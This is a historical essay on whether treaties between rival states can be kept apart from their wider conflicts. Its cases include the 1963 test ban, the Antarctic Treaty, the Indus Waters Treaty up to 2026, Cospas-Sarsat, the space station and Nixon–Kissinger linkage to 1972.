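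The withdrawal clause also caused disagreement. The Soviet draft would have let a government leave the treaty for almost any reason. At a White House meeting on 18 July, Under Secretary of State George Ball objected that it would allow withdrawal for reasons unconnected with the test ban, and doubted that the Senate would approve it. He added that Moscow had justified its return to testing in 1961 in much the same terms. The negotiators wrote some compartmentalization into the final text, which allows withdrawal only over extraordinary events "related to the subject matter of this Treaty". Each party still judges for itself whether such events have occurred, but it would be hard to justify withdrawing over a new tariff or a crisis over Berlin.

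Khrushchev brought up trade on the opening day of the test ban talks. He complained that Washington had stopped West German companies from selling steel pipe to the Soviet Union, and blamed the American ambassador, Foy Kohler, who was present. He also wanted the United States to repeal a "discriminatory law", and said there would be no confidence between the two countries until it did. He didn't name the law, but probably meant the rule that denied communist countries ordinary tariff rates. He insisted that he did not need American trade, and he made neither complaint a condition of the test ban.

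Harriman replied that if the talks made progress, a change in the law could at least be discussed. He therefore came closer than Khrushchev to linking trade with the treaty. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*, his instructions were then revised at that day's White House meeting to take "a more affirmative position on trade".

### Was the wheat a reward?

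On 9 October 1963, two days after ratifying the test ban, Kennedy announced that he would let private dealers sell about 4 million tons of surplus wheat to the Soviet Union and its allies, for an estimated $250 million. Khrushchev was buying grain that autumn because of a bad harvest, though he had earlier boasted to Harriman that better harvests would one day let him offer grain to the United States.

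The timing made the sale look like a reward, and some officials had been thinking of trade in similar terms. *Building Bridges* (Glancey, 1997) cites a State Department memorandum suggesting that more trade might be one concession in a package to improve relations. Kennedy called the sale "one more hopeful sign" of a more peaceful world.

But the three governments had signed the test ban in early August, and the Soviets did not approach Washington for wheat until the autumn, so Khrushchev can hardly have signed to get it. Kennedy did not have to relax the embargo either, since the United States had never had a policy against selling food to the Soviet bloc. The reasons Kennedy (1963) gave in *The President's News Conference* were mostly domestic. Taxpayers were paying to store about a billion bushels of unsold wheat, the country needed the gold, and Australia and the NATO allies were already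 selling the communist states 10 to 15 million tons. He denied that the sale was a new trade policy, and said that such a policy would have to wait for "the settlement of many matters". That condition was a mild form of linkage, but he did not apply it to the wheat.

According to Glancey, the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, told Moscow to get rid of the Berlin Wall if it wanted 300,000 tons of German grain. Moscow had other suppliers, so it was never likely to agree, and Kennedy thought the demand foolish. Adenauer's cabinet put off the decision until he had left office, and his successor quickly approved the sale with the Wall still standing.

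American dealers sold the Soviet Union 1.7 million tons of wheat for about $135 million, as Time's *Half Baked* reported, rather than the 2.5 million tons they had expected to sell. The sale was still worth more than six times everything the United States had exported there in 1962. If anyone meant the wheat as a reward, other Americans undermined it, since the Senate had fought over credit terms and dockworkers had boycotted the shipments for nine days. More likely, the treaty made the sale easier to defend at home, and Kennedy had enough reasons to sell even without it.

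### Outer space and the spread of nuclear weapons

At the same news conference, Kennedy said that both governments had declared they would not put weapons in space, and that nobody could verify the Soviet promise. The two governments turned the declarations into the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Negotiators argued mainly about access to future installations on the Moon and a Soviet demand for equal use of other countries' satellite-tracking stations, and the embargo was not a sticking point.

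The Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer because it involved Germany. Washington had been planning a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, to give its allies a part in their own nuclear defence. Moscow, which had fought Germany twice in living memory, saw the plan as a way for West Germany to get nuclear weapons and called it the main obstacle to a treaty. In 1966 the Americans gave up the plan, and the Soviets stopped objecting to the American nuclear weapons already in Western Europe, which stayed in American custody.

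According to McDonnell, Gromyko told the Americans that year that his government would pursue the treaty "despite Vietnam and other difficulties". McDonnell does not mention anyone naming the embargo as one of those difficulties. In *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* (War on the Rocks, 2018), William Potter and Sarah Bidgood also credit personal trust between negotiators. The American negotiator George Bunn and his Soviet counterpart, Roland Timerbaev, settled the scope of international inspections on a hike near Lake Geneva. Such friendships probably help most when both governments already want a deal, as they did after China's first nuclear test in 1964.

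### Did the missile crisis make agreement possible?

The Soviet and American governments did not need a scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis to cooperate on nuclear weapons, though fear after the crisis is a common explanation for the agreements. They had stopped testing four years before the crisis, under a moratorium that covered underground tests, which the 1963 treaty did not. They first sounded each other out on non-proliferation in the spring of 1962, and the Western draft of the test-ban treaty that Harriman took to Moscow was dated 27 August 1962, two months before the crisis.

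A weaker version is more plausible. Khrushchev rejected a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959 as "deceptive to the world" but accepted a similar one in 1963. Harriman offered a different explanation for the change in a later *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, where he wrote that Khrushchev's first preoccupation was his battle with the Chinese communists. That battle would have given Khrushchev a reason to want a success with the West. The two explanations are compatible, and it is hard to tell from the negotiating record how much each mattered.

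The Cuban missile crisis did not settle the argument over inspection. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that in July 1962 the departing American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, predicted Khrushchev would accept one or two inspections a year at most and probably none. Thompson thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. A year later, after the crisis, Khrushchev refused any inspections. The crisis influenced the hotline agreement most, because the hotline addressed a communication failure that both leaders had just experienced.

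### An old embargo and a new one

The other explanation is that the embargo was already thirteen years old by 1963. Moscow knew roughly what the West would not sell and had made other arrangements, so it had no new harm to respond to. Governments usually retaliate soon after a measure appears. To punish the West for CoCom by refusing to talk, Khrushchev would have had to refuse more or less permanently, which would have harmed his own interests. The explanation also fits 1958, when CoCom was shortening its list in the same months that the two sides were arranging the moratorium.

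The steel pipe restriction is evidence against this, because it was new. It dated from 1962, and Khrushchev resented it enough to raise it with Harriman, but he still signed the test ban. The non-proliferation talks also continued despite new provocations. Glancey describes how Congress, angry about Vietnam, raised the penalties for breaking export controls in 1965 and the next year barred sales of surplus food to countries that shipped goods to North Vietnam or Cuba.

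The embargo was already settled, which may explain why hardly anyone mentioned CoCom, but the agreements also survived new restrictions, so something else must have protected them. One reason is that the embargo could obstruct very little in them. None of them sent American inspectors into the Soviet Union, and only the hotline depended on new equipment at both ends. The new restrictions were also fairly mild. Khrushchev told Harriman that the Soviet Union made enough pipe of its own, and thanked the Americans for saving him from having to order any from West Germany. He may have been hiding some annoyance, but restrictions he could dismiss this easily were a small provocation, and more painful ones might have brought a different reply.

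## Single-purpose treaties between hostile states, from 1959 to the suspension of the Indus treaty

The nuclear agreements of the 1960s were still new when the decade ended, so their survival until then is weak evidence of how long an agreement can stay clear of a wider conflict. Treaties on other subjects provide a longer record. In 1959 twelve countries agreed to set aside their disputes over Antarctica, and the agreement still holds. India and Pakistan divided the rivers of the Indus basin by treaty in 1960 and kept to the division through three wars, until India suspended the treaty in April 2025.

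### Cooperation by task

The scholar David Mitrany made the classic case for such treaties in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He argued for *functionalism*, the idea that governments should cooperate on particular tasks, such as running a railway or controlling a disease, and leave questions of sovereignty alone. Specialists would run an agency for each task, with only the powers the task required. Mitrany hoped that "a spreading web of international activities and agencies" would gradually make political divisions matter less.

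He was therefore claiming both that technical cooperation can continue during a political conflict and that it will eventually weaken the conflict. Compartmentalization depends only on the first claim.

Writing about Western Europe in 1966, the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann made the influential objection that governments will cooperate on welfare and commerce because they can live with losing a little there, but will not take the same chances with security or national standing, where a loss may be permanent. If he was right, functional treaties last only while the stakes are low, and a treaty that diplomats think they have insulated from politics survives only because nobody wants to fight over its subject. It can also be hard to say what counts as technical. The height of a dam's spillway, for example, is an engineering question, but it becomes a political one when the country downstream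 starts to worry about drought.

### Antarctica and the Falklands War

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of British men landing at Hope Bay, on the Antarctic Peninsula. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed no territory, but each said it had grounds to do so later.

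Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty deals with these claims without deciding who is right. Joining does not require a country to give up its claim or recognize anyone else's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can be "a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim", according to *The Antarctic Treaty Text*, reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. No country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Britain can therefore run a station on land that Argentina considers its own, and Argentina does not weaken its claim by tolerating it. Some governments still tried to strengthen their claims. In late 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its base at Hope Bay so that she would give birth there. Her son was born in January 1978, but under Article IV his birth did not strengthen Argentina's claim.

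The treaty also bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. Under Article VII of the official text from Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1961), each country that takes part in the regular treaty meetings may appoint observers to check compliance. These observers may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time, enter any station, examine ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading, and photograph from the air. Governments must give each other advance notice of expeditions and of any military personnel they send to help the scientists.

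Moscow accepted all this, although Khrushchev had rejected Open Skies in 1955 and in 1963 would refuse even a few inspections a year on Soviet soil. American observers inspected Soviet Antarctic stations in 1964. The most likely reason is that the stations held scientists and fuel drums, while the Soviet interior held missiles. That fits McDonnell's view that inspection is easier to accept when neither side expects the other to gain much from it.

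Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, and the ten-week war that followed killed about 900 people. The Antarctic Treaty covers only the area south of 60° South, and the Falklands lie at about 52°. Both countries had stations inside the treaty area, but neither fought there. They came closest on 20 June, when the Royal Navy removed an Argentine station from Southern Thule, about 60 kilometres north of the line. That same month, British and Argentine delegates attended the opening session of talks in Wellington on Antarctic minerals.

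This was compartmentalization under severe pressure. Article IV probably helped, because seizing a rival's station would not have strengthened either country's legal claim. But neither side had much reason to fight in Antarctica, since there were no garrisons to defeat, winter was setting in, and the islands they both wanted were elsewhere.

The treaty's present strains come mostly from resources that countries might want in Antarctica. A protocol signed in 1991 and in force since 1998 prohibits all activities related to mineral resources, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2013). Any party entitled to vote at treaty meetings can request a review of the mining ban from 2048, though the ban does not expire then. In 2024 a British parliamentary committee heard evidence that Russian seismic surveys in the Weddell Sea looked like prospecting for oil. Russia describes the surveys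 as science. Russia and China have also blocked new marine reserves, which need every member's consent. At the 2022 treaty meeting in Berlin, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, many delegates walked out when the Russian delegation spoke. These disputes have made new decisions harder, but the inspections and the ban on military bases have continued.

### How India and Pakistan divided six rivers

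The Indus treaty governs river water that India and Pakistan both need badly. In April 1948, less than a year after the partition of British India, officials in Indian Punjab shut off canals that watered Pakistani farms. The World Bank later brokered nine years of negotiations, and Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru and President Ayub Khan signed the treaty in Karachi on 19 September 1960.

The two countries took three rivers each instead of sharing every river. India received the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej, and Pakistan received the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab. India's rivers carry about 33 million acre-feet of water a year and Pakistan's about 135 million, according to Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026). (An acre-foot covers an acre one foot deep.) But Pakistan's three rivers flow through Indian-held territory first. The treaty allows India to use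 them for households, some irrigation and *run-of-river* power stations, which generate electricity from the passing flow and store little water.

Pakistan needed new canals and dams to replace the water it had been getting from India's three rivers. India agreed to contribute £62.06 million in ten annual instalments through the World Bank. Kashmir Life reports that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Germany and New Zealand helped raise about $895 million for the construction. Third parties therefore supplied much of the money that made the division of the rivers acceptable, and neither India nor Pakistan had to make a concession over Kashmir to get the other's consent.

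Several clauses in *The Indus Waters Treaty* (1960) seem designed to keep other quarrels out:

- India had to pay its instalments without deducting anything that Pakistan owed it on other accounts.
- The treaty covers only the use of the rivers and matters incidental to it, and neither country may cite it in support of other claims.
- It has no end date and no withdrawal clause. It continues until both governments ratify another treaty to end it.

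The Indus treaty doesn't let either government withdraw on its own for any reason, while the 1963 test ban lets a government withdraw over extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject.

Each government appoints a commissioner, normally a senior engineer, and the two form the Permanent Indus Commission. They must meet at least once a year, tour the rivers every five years and promptly visit any site either asks to see. Visiting commissioners have diplomatic protection similar to that of UN delegates, so an ordinary police or customs dispute should not stop them. The governments must also exchange their daily river measurements once a month.

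Disagreements under the Indus treaty can escalate through three levels. The World Bank explains that the commission handles "questions", a neutral expert resolves "differences", and a court of arbitration deals with "disputes". The neutral expert is an engineer, while the court is a temporary panel of lawyers and engineers. Either government can start arbitration if negotiations fail. Pakistan has used both the neutral expert and the court to challenge Indian power projects. According to India's Ministry of Water Resources, a neutral expert ruled on the Baglihar dam in 2007, and a court gave its final award on Kishenganga in 2013.

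### Three wars and a long decline

India and Pakistan fought in 1965, 1971 and 1999, but neither renounced the Indus treaty. India kept up its payments through the 1965 war. Chatham House's *India and Pakistan still cannot agree to restore the Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) attributes the treaty's survival through these conflicts to a shared understanding that water could be at least partly insulated from the rivalry.

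That understanding was weakening well before 2025. After militants attacked an Indian army base at Uri in September 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi reportedly told officials that blood and water could not flow together, and India put off the commission's talks for some months. The two countries also disagreed over how to settle disputes under the treaty. In August 2016 Pakistan had asked for a court of arbitration on two Indian power stations, Kishenganga and Ratle, and in October India asked for a neutral expert on largely the same questions. The World Bank, which helps to appoint both, paused the appointments in December and did not resume them until 2022, when the court and the expert both started work. India took part in the expert's proceedings but has never accepted the court as legitimate.

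The commission's engineers last met in May 2022. India then sent notices in 2023 and 2024 asking to renegotiate the treaty (The Express Tribune, 2026). By this point the two governments also disagreed about which tribunal could hear their disputes.

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day, India put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" and said it would resume the treaty only once Pakistan had "credibly and irrevocably" stopped supporting cross-border terrorism.

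The suspension was explicit linkage, with a public demand and a stated condition for lifting the penalty. But the condition is very hard to meet. Pakistan denies supporting the attackers, so a promise to stop would sound like a confession, and India alone decides what counts as credible and irrevocable.

India also cited population changes and the need for clean energy in its letter to Pakistan of 24 April, quoted in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025), and referred to its earlier requests for changes to the treaty. If India suspended the treaty over terrorism, an end to the attacks should restore it, but India would still want better terms if those were its main aim. In the letter, India tried to connect the two issues by arguing that terrorism had kept it from making full use of its rights on the rivers, which would make the link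 substantive as well as tactical.

### The rulings since 2025

In June 2025 the arbitrators ruled unanimously that India's announcement of the suspension could not stop a case that had already begun. They expressly left undecided whether the suspension was justified, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025), though some reports took the decision as a ruling against the suspension itself. Two months later, in a more general interpretation of the treaty, they held that India must "let flow" the western rivers (Krishnan, *Can India and Pakistan move past their Indus water row?*, 2025). An award in May 2026 dealt with how much water India's power stations may hold back.

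The arbitrators ruled on 31 August 2026 that the treaty remained fully in force despite India's suspension. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) sets out their reasoning. They held that neither the treaty nor a general appeal to sovereignty allows one side to suspend it. Even if India proved that Pakistan supported terrorism, they reasoned, this would not be a material breach of a treaty that is only about water. They found no evidence that terrorism had kept India from building power stations on the western rivers, and noted that it had built many. They also rejected India's argument that circumstances had changed fundamentally since 1960, partly because the two governments could have foreseen some of the changes.

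So the treaty is legally compartmentalized about as thoroughly as a treaty can be, but that has not made India comply. Its foreign ministry replied that the rulings would have "no effect on India's actions", according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026). The arbitrators also ordered India not to raise the dam wall and power intake at Ratle above certain levels until 90 days after the neutral expert rules on the design, which should happen by July 2027, but they have no means of stopping construction.

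India has done less to the rivers than its announcement might suggest. It has stopped sharing flood and flow data, flushed silt from two reservoirs without notice, and briefly held back the Chenab. It has also invited bids for a tunnel that would divert about 1.9 million acre-feet a year from the Chenab, or 1.4% of the flow of the three western rivers allotted to Pakistan. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) explains that India can use little more of these rivers without reservoirs, and Vatsa (2026), in *India-Pakistan Water Row*, expects large-scale storage or diversion to take years. For now, losing flood warnings may endanger Pakistan more than losing water.

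In June 2026 Pakistan's climate minister, Musadik Malik, threatened to "cut off that hand" that tried to take Pakistan's water. In November he went to Delhi for a regional forum and said he would discuss the Indus Waters Treaty if India invited him to, according to The New Indian Express' *Pak minister seeks India's invitation for talks on Indus Waters Treaty* (2026). India had not invited him to talks, and its foreign ministry said there was "absolutely no change" in its position, according to The Hitavada's *With Pak minister at SCO, India says its IWT position unchanged* (2026).

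### Rescue satellites and a shared space station

In November 1979 the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and France agreed to build Cospas-Sarsat, a satellite system that locates ships and aircraft in distress. A beacon on a sinking ship transmits a radio signal, a passing satellite relays it to a ground station, and computers there calculate the ship's position from how the signal's frequency shifts as the satellite moves. A control centre then alerts the nearest rescue service.

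The satellite rescue agreement was a month old when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. In 1982 Washington let its general agreement with Moscow on space cooperation lapse because of martial law in Poland, but the rescue project went ahead. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite that June. In September it picked up the signal of a small plane that had crashed in British Columbia, and rescuers reached the three people on board. The system has since helped save tens of thousands of people, and it kept operating after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

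The partners each provide their own satellites and ground stations, and need to agree only on the signals and the format of the alerts. None has to hand over a satellite or let a rival inspect one. A country that left would save little money and would still have sailors who needed rescuing.

The International Space Station is much harder to divide. The United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada have assembled and run it since 1998. Russian engines raise its orbit, while American solar panels provide most of its power and American gyroscopes help hold it steady. When NASA broke off most contact with the Russian government over Crimea in April 2014, it exempted the station. American astronauts could reach it only on Russian rockets. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister whom the United States had just sanctioned, suggested that they use a trampoline, but Russia kept selling them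 seats.

The partnership survived even though an American company, SpaceX, could carry the crews by 2022. That July the two space agencies agreed to swap seats, with an American flying on a Russian spacecraft and a Russian on an American one. In 2023 Russia committed to the station until 2028. But the European Space Agency suspended its joint Mars mission with Russia in March 2022, six months before the planned launch. The rover could be stored until it had a new lander, whereas the station would have been in serious trouble if either main partner had left.

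Mutual dependence can keep rivals in a joint project but gives them no reason to start one. Since 2011 the US Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China without special clearance.

### Which features did the work?

| | Antarctic Treaty | Indus Waters Treaty | Cospas-Sarsat | Space station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | Remote continent, national stations | Three rivers each, but Pakistan's cross Indian-held land | Each partner has its own equipment | Very little |
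| Outside guarantor | None | World Bank, with limited duties | None | None |
| End date | None | None | 15 years from 1988, then automatic five-year renewals | Partners extend it periodically |
| Standing staff | Secretariat only since 2004 | Two commissioners since 1960 | Secretariat and control centres | Joint crews and control rooms |
| Military value | Low | Low, but vital to farming | Low | Fairly low |
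| Gain from stopping alone | Little so far | Growing for India | Almost none | None without losing the station |
| Late 2026 | Working | Suspended by India | Working | Working |

The Indus treaty has no end date, so the two governments never faced a scheduled renewal at which either might have made new demands. The lack of an end date also gave the arbitrators a strong legal argument. But India was able to stop carrying out the treaty without terminating it, by declaring it in "abeyance", a status that the treaty's procedures do not provide for.

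Having permanent staff does not explain which treaties lasted either. The Indus treaty had commissioners from the start and was still suspended, while the Antarctic Treaty survived the Falklands War more than twenty years before it had a secretariat. The Indus commissioners settled many small problems that might otherwise have reached ministers, but they worked for their governments, which could stop sending them to meetings.

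The World Bank was the only outside guarantor in the four cases, and the treaty it backed is the one that broke down. Its money was very important in 1960, but once Pakistan had its canals and dams, the Bank had little left to offer or withhold under the treaty. The arbitrators describe its remaining role as "essentially ministerial". In practice, it makes appointments and handles some of the administration.

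Physical separation is more useful when it is complete. Cospas-Sarsat's partners can each run their own equipment whatever the others do. India and Pakistan divided their rivers by treaty, so they no longer had to agree every season on how much water each would get, but India remained upstream and could still affect the flow into Pakistan.

The last feature, low military value, comes closer to an explanation but is too narrow. India can get water, electricity and pressure on Pakistan from the Chenab, though no new weapon in the usual sense. Pakistan is downstream and cannot respond by withholding water, so in the terms of the repeated game, it could only ever impose a small loss on India within the treaty. The treaty held anyway, probably in part because India had few dams and so had little to gain from breaking it. India also had to consider foreign opinion and the risk of war, and Pakistan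 still says that stopping its water would be an act of war.

India's potential gain from ending its cooperation under the treaty has grown with its population, its need for electricity and its ability to build dams. Chatham House adds that permanent snow and ice cover in the basin shrank by up to 24.8% between 2001 and 2021, and that the treaty has no mechanism to deal with this. The treaty's survival for 65 years therefore showed that, under slowly changing conditions, neither government had yet found it worthwhile to use it against the other. It did not prove that the treaty was insulated from their wider conflict.

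Hoffmann's objection needs correcting, because the stakes on the Indus were never low. The rivers supply about 80% of Pakistan's farms, and the treaty still lasted for decades. Whether a treaty lasts seems to depend more on how much a government could gain by walking out than on how important the subject is. The case counts more heavily against Mitrany's larger hope, since decades of cooperation between water engineers did not bring a settlement in Kashmir any closer.

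Four cases cannot establish this firmly, especially since three of them are famous because they lasted. The explanation could be tested in Antarctica if mining there ever becomes profitable. A government could then gain a great deal by leaving the treaty, and Article IV would have to hold despite an incentive that Britain and Argentina did not have in 1982.

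## Nixon and Kissinger's linkage policy, 1969–1972

President Lyndon Johnson had kept the non-proliferation talks apart from the war in Vietnam, but his successor, Richard Nixon, did not want to continue this practice. On 4 February 1969, two weeks after taking office, Nixon wrote to Secretary of State William Rogers that the Soviet leaders could not expect "to reap the benefits of cooperation in one area" while exploiting tension in another. He was willing to go on insulating cultural and scientific exchanges from politics, but not the most important issues. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had sent him the text to sign. The letter appears in *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*, a State Department collection of documents.

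According to *The New Balance in Asia*, Nixon and Kissinger wanted to avoid what they called "selective détente", in which Moscow could be difficult on some questions and still enjoy better relations on others.

### What kind of linkage was it?

Nixon told Rogers that he did not mean to create "artificial linkages" between particular issues. He thought the great issues were already connected, because crisis in one place and cooperation in another "cannot long be sustained simultaneously". In his memoirs, *White House Years* (1979), Kissinger similarly distinguished links that a diplomat chooses to make from links that exist in reality. These are close to tactical and substantive linkage, respectively. He argued there that the actions of major powers are "inevitably related" (quoted in Hardt, *The Prophet as Statesman*, 1984).

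But in the one example Nixon gave, he wanted the timing of strategic arms talks to depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris peace talks on Vietnam, and he wanted to keep open the option of no talks at all. This link was tactical, because a ceiling on missiles would work the same way with or without a ceasefire in Vietnam. Nixon had been blunter at a National Security Council meeting on 25 January, when he said he needed Soviet help to change Hanoi's policy and called the arms talks "certainly the carrot".

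A better argument that the link was real rests on public opinion. A president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and senators who have just watched the Soviet Union invade a neighbour may refuse. Nixon's assistant Robert Ellsworth made this argument to the Soviet chargé d'affaires, Yuri Tcherniakov, on 29 January. He warned that Nixon would have a political problem in ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty if Moscow made an issue of a West German assembly due to meet in West Berlin. This kind of link exists whether or not anyone plans to bargain with it, though a president can strengthen or weaken it by what he tells voters.

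### What Washington wanted from Moscow

On 2 January 1969, before Nixon's inauguration, Kissinger told Boris Sedov, a Soviet intelligence officer working as a diplomat, that the new administration wanted more progress on Vietnam and the Middle East before it committed to arms talks. Johnson had already postponed the talks once, because Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the month before they were due to open on 30 September.

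Linkage also covered Berlin. Before Nixon first met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 17 February, Kissinger advised him to say that a crisis there "could throw a shadow over our relations", according to the State Department. Nixon later approved Kissinger's proposal to tie the negotiations over Berlin to progress in the arms talks, and the arms talks to a freeze in the Soviet missile build-up.

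The most important linkage was to Vietnam. In April 1969 Kissinger suggested to Dobrynin that Cyrus Vance, a former deputy defence secretary, go to Moscow to discuss arms limits and meet a North Vietnamese envoy on the same trip. Moscow never gave a formal answer. In *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin June 11 1969*, Kissinger (1969) told Nixon he had said Moscow could have more trade and a summit meeting if the war ended, but that there was "no prospect" of a summit without a settlement. Dobrynin complained that the Americans always seemed to link things. Kissinger replied that a student of Marxism must believe in objective factors, and that Hanoi's attempt to undermine the president was one.

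Dobrynin's report of the same conversation, which Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko sent to the Politburo, gives a different impression. It attributes Nixon's caution about a summit mainly to domestic politics and the likely reaction abroad. Dobrynin expected American pressure over Vietnam to affect other negotiations, perhaps only by slowing them down. He also reported a hint that Washington might turn to "other alternatives" if Hanoi kept obstructing the peace talks. Kissinger hoped that, in that event, Soviet–American relations would not fall below a dangerous minimum. He was therefore asking Moscow to keep an American escalation in Vietnam from damaging the relationship, even though Nixon's policy was to make the relationship depend on Soviet conduct elsewhere.

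### Why the arms talks began anyway

On 7 February Llewellyn Thompson, who had just finished his second term as ambassador to Moscow, urged Kissinger and Nixon in person not to make the start of arms talks depend on political concessions. He thought this might have the opposite of the intended effect, and he left with the impression that Nixon was inclined to agree. Thompson also thought that fixing a date for the talks would make Soviet trouble over Berlin less likely. Rogers and Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to start soon as well. Even Kissinger's own staff did not consistently support linkage. In January Helmut Sonnenfeldt had drafted a briefing paper advising that the United States should "not be reluctant to compartmentalize" when that suited its interests.

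The Soviets objected to conditions but were willing to discuss several subjects at once. Tcherniakov told Ellsworth that his government was very sensitive to any suggestion of "blackmail", but he believed it would agree to open talks on missiles, Vietnam, Europe and the Middle East simultaneously. Dobrynin told Nixon much the same about missiles and the Middle East. Washington therefore could not easily refuse to talk about missiles on the ground that Moscow would not talk about the rest, and a promise to negotiate was hardly worth a major Soviet concession on Vietnam.

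By June Washington had offered to begin arms talks. Moscow had been pressing for an early start but now took until October to propose a date, and the delegations met in Helsinki on 17 November. The talks began even though the Soviets had not delivered a settlement in Vietnam or the Middle East. Their delay is also evidence against the idea that they wanted the talks badly enough to make concessions for them. Moscow may have been waiting to see whether Congress would cancel a planned American missile defence system without any Soviet concession. The Senate spent the summer debating whether to fund the system, which survived an August vote only because the senators were evenly split.

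### Missiles, defences and Berlin

Smith's delegation met the Soviets in Helsinki and Vienna for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), while Kissinger and Dobrynin bargained privately through what they called the Channel. The Soviets wanted to limit missile defences first, but the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles too. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would work on both.

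That link between limits on defence and limits on offence succeeded, and the two were related in substance. A country that can shoot down incoming missiles weakens its rival's ability to retaliate, which gives the rival a reason to build more missiles. Limits on defence therefore make limits on offence easier to accept. The resulting Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and had no end date. The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles was to last five years. Each side checked compliance using satellites and other monitoring from outside the rival's territory, so neither agreement required inspectors to visit.

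Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, gives the main ceilings:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 656 | 740 |

The agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missiles, but the United States had started to put several warheads on each of its own. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, put the totals at about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. Each side could point to a lead, which probably helped both sign despite their worries about relative gains. The American lead was temporary, because the agreement did not limit warheads and the Soviets began to deploy multiple-warhead missiles in 1974.

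The effect of linkage on Berlin is harder to judge. In September 1971 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union agreed on rules that secured civilian traffic between West Germany and West Berlin. Nixon and Kissinger could count this as a result of linkage. But West Germany was also using linkage. It would not ratify a treaty accepting Europe's post-war borders until there was a satisfactory agreement on Berlin. Moscow wanted that treaty very much, and in turn refused to bring the Berlin agreement into force until West Germany had ratified the treaty. The West German demand could have produced the Berlin agreement even if the United States had not linked Berlin to SALT.

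### The mining of Haiphong

On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam launched a large offensive against the South, using Soviet tanks and artillery. On 8 May, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, Nixon announced that the United States was mining Haiphong and the North's other ports, through which most Soviet supplies arrived. In the same speech he reminded the Soviet leaders that the two countries were close to agreements on nuclear arms and trade.

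Kissinger thought Moscow would probably cancel the summit. He later wrote in his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that the American actions "threatened the entire edifice" he and Dobrynin had been building. Nixon was prepared to risk the arms agreement. According to Kieninger, he had told Kissinger two days before the speech that he "couldn't care less" about SALT.

The Soviet government condemned the mining but did not cancel the summit. On 11 May the Soviet trade minister, Nikolai Patolichev, called on Nixon at the White House, and when reporters asked about the summit he seemed surprised that anyone doubted it. Nixon arrived in Moscow on 22 May. Two evenings later, at a country house outside the city, Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues attacked him over Vietnam for about three hours. They all then had dinner together, and Kissinger and Gromyko resumed their missile negotiations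 that night. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on 26 May.

Supporters of linkage can argue that Moscow tolerated the blockade of its ally North Vietnam because linkage had given it so much to lose. The argument has some merit, since in 1969 the Soviets would have had no arms agreement and little prospect of trade to protect. But Nixon had wanted the arms talks to bring Soviet help in ending the war, and the war was still going on. The Soviets continued to supply Hanoi, partly by rail through China, and Nixon attended the summit that Kissinger had said could not take place without a settlement. The Soviet head of state, Nikolai Podgorny, did go to Hanoi in June to discuss the American terms, so Nixon got a little diplomatic help, though much less than he had wanted.

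The Soviet evidence points more towards compartmentalization. In his memoirs, *In Confidence* (1995), Dobrynin describes a divided leadership in which Podgorny and the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, opposed receiving Nixon. Their opponents prevailed by arguing that cancelling the visit would give Hanoi a veto over Soviet relations with the United States. Brezhnev had other reasons to avoid a quarrel. The West German parliament was about to vote on the treaty he wanted, and Nixon had visited Beijing in February. If Brezhnev feared an American partnership with China, he had reason to keep Nixon's visit to Moscow on schedule.

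The prospect of agreements therefore seems to have protected Washington from retaliation more than it changed Soviet policy in Vietnam. Moscow kept the war separate from the arms agreements because it wanted the agreements, and Washington also kept them separate by signing while Soviet weapons were still reaching the battlefield. Contrary to what Nixon had told Rogers, crisis in one place and cooperation in another were compatible, at least for that month.

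### Grain, tariffs and a wartime debt

Nixon planned to use trade as a reward, deciding in May 1969 to loosen restrictions on commerce with the Soviet Union only when relations had improved enough. Congress was less patient and passed a more permissive export control law that December. In June 1971, a few weeks after the breakthrough on SALT, Nixon began to relax his own position by dropping a rule that American ships must carry half of any grain sold to the Soviet Union. In his agenda for the summit, which the State Department has published, he called economic relations perhaps the most obvious field for cooperation and added that progress on the major international issues would make it easier.

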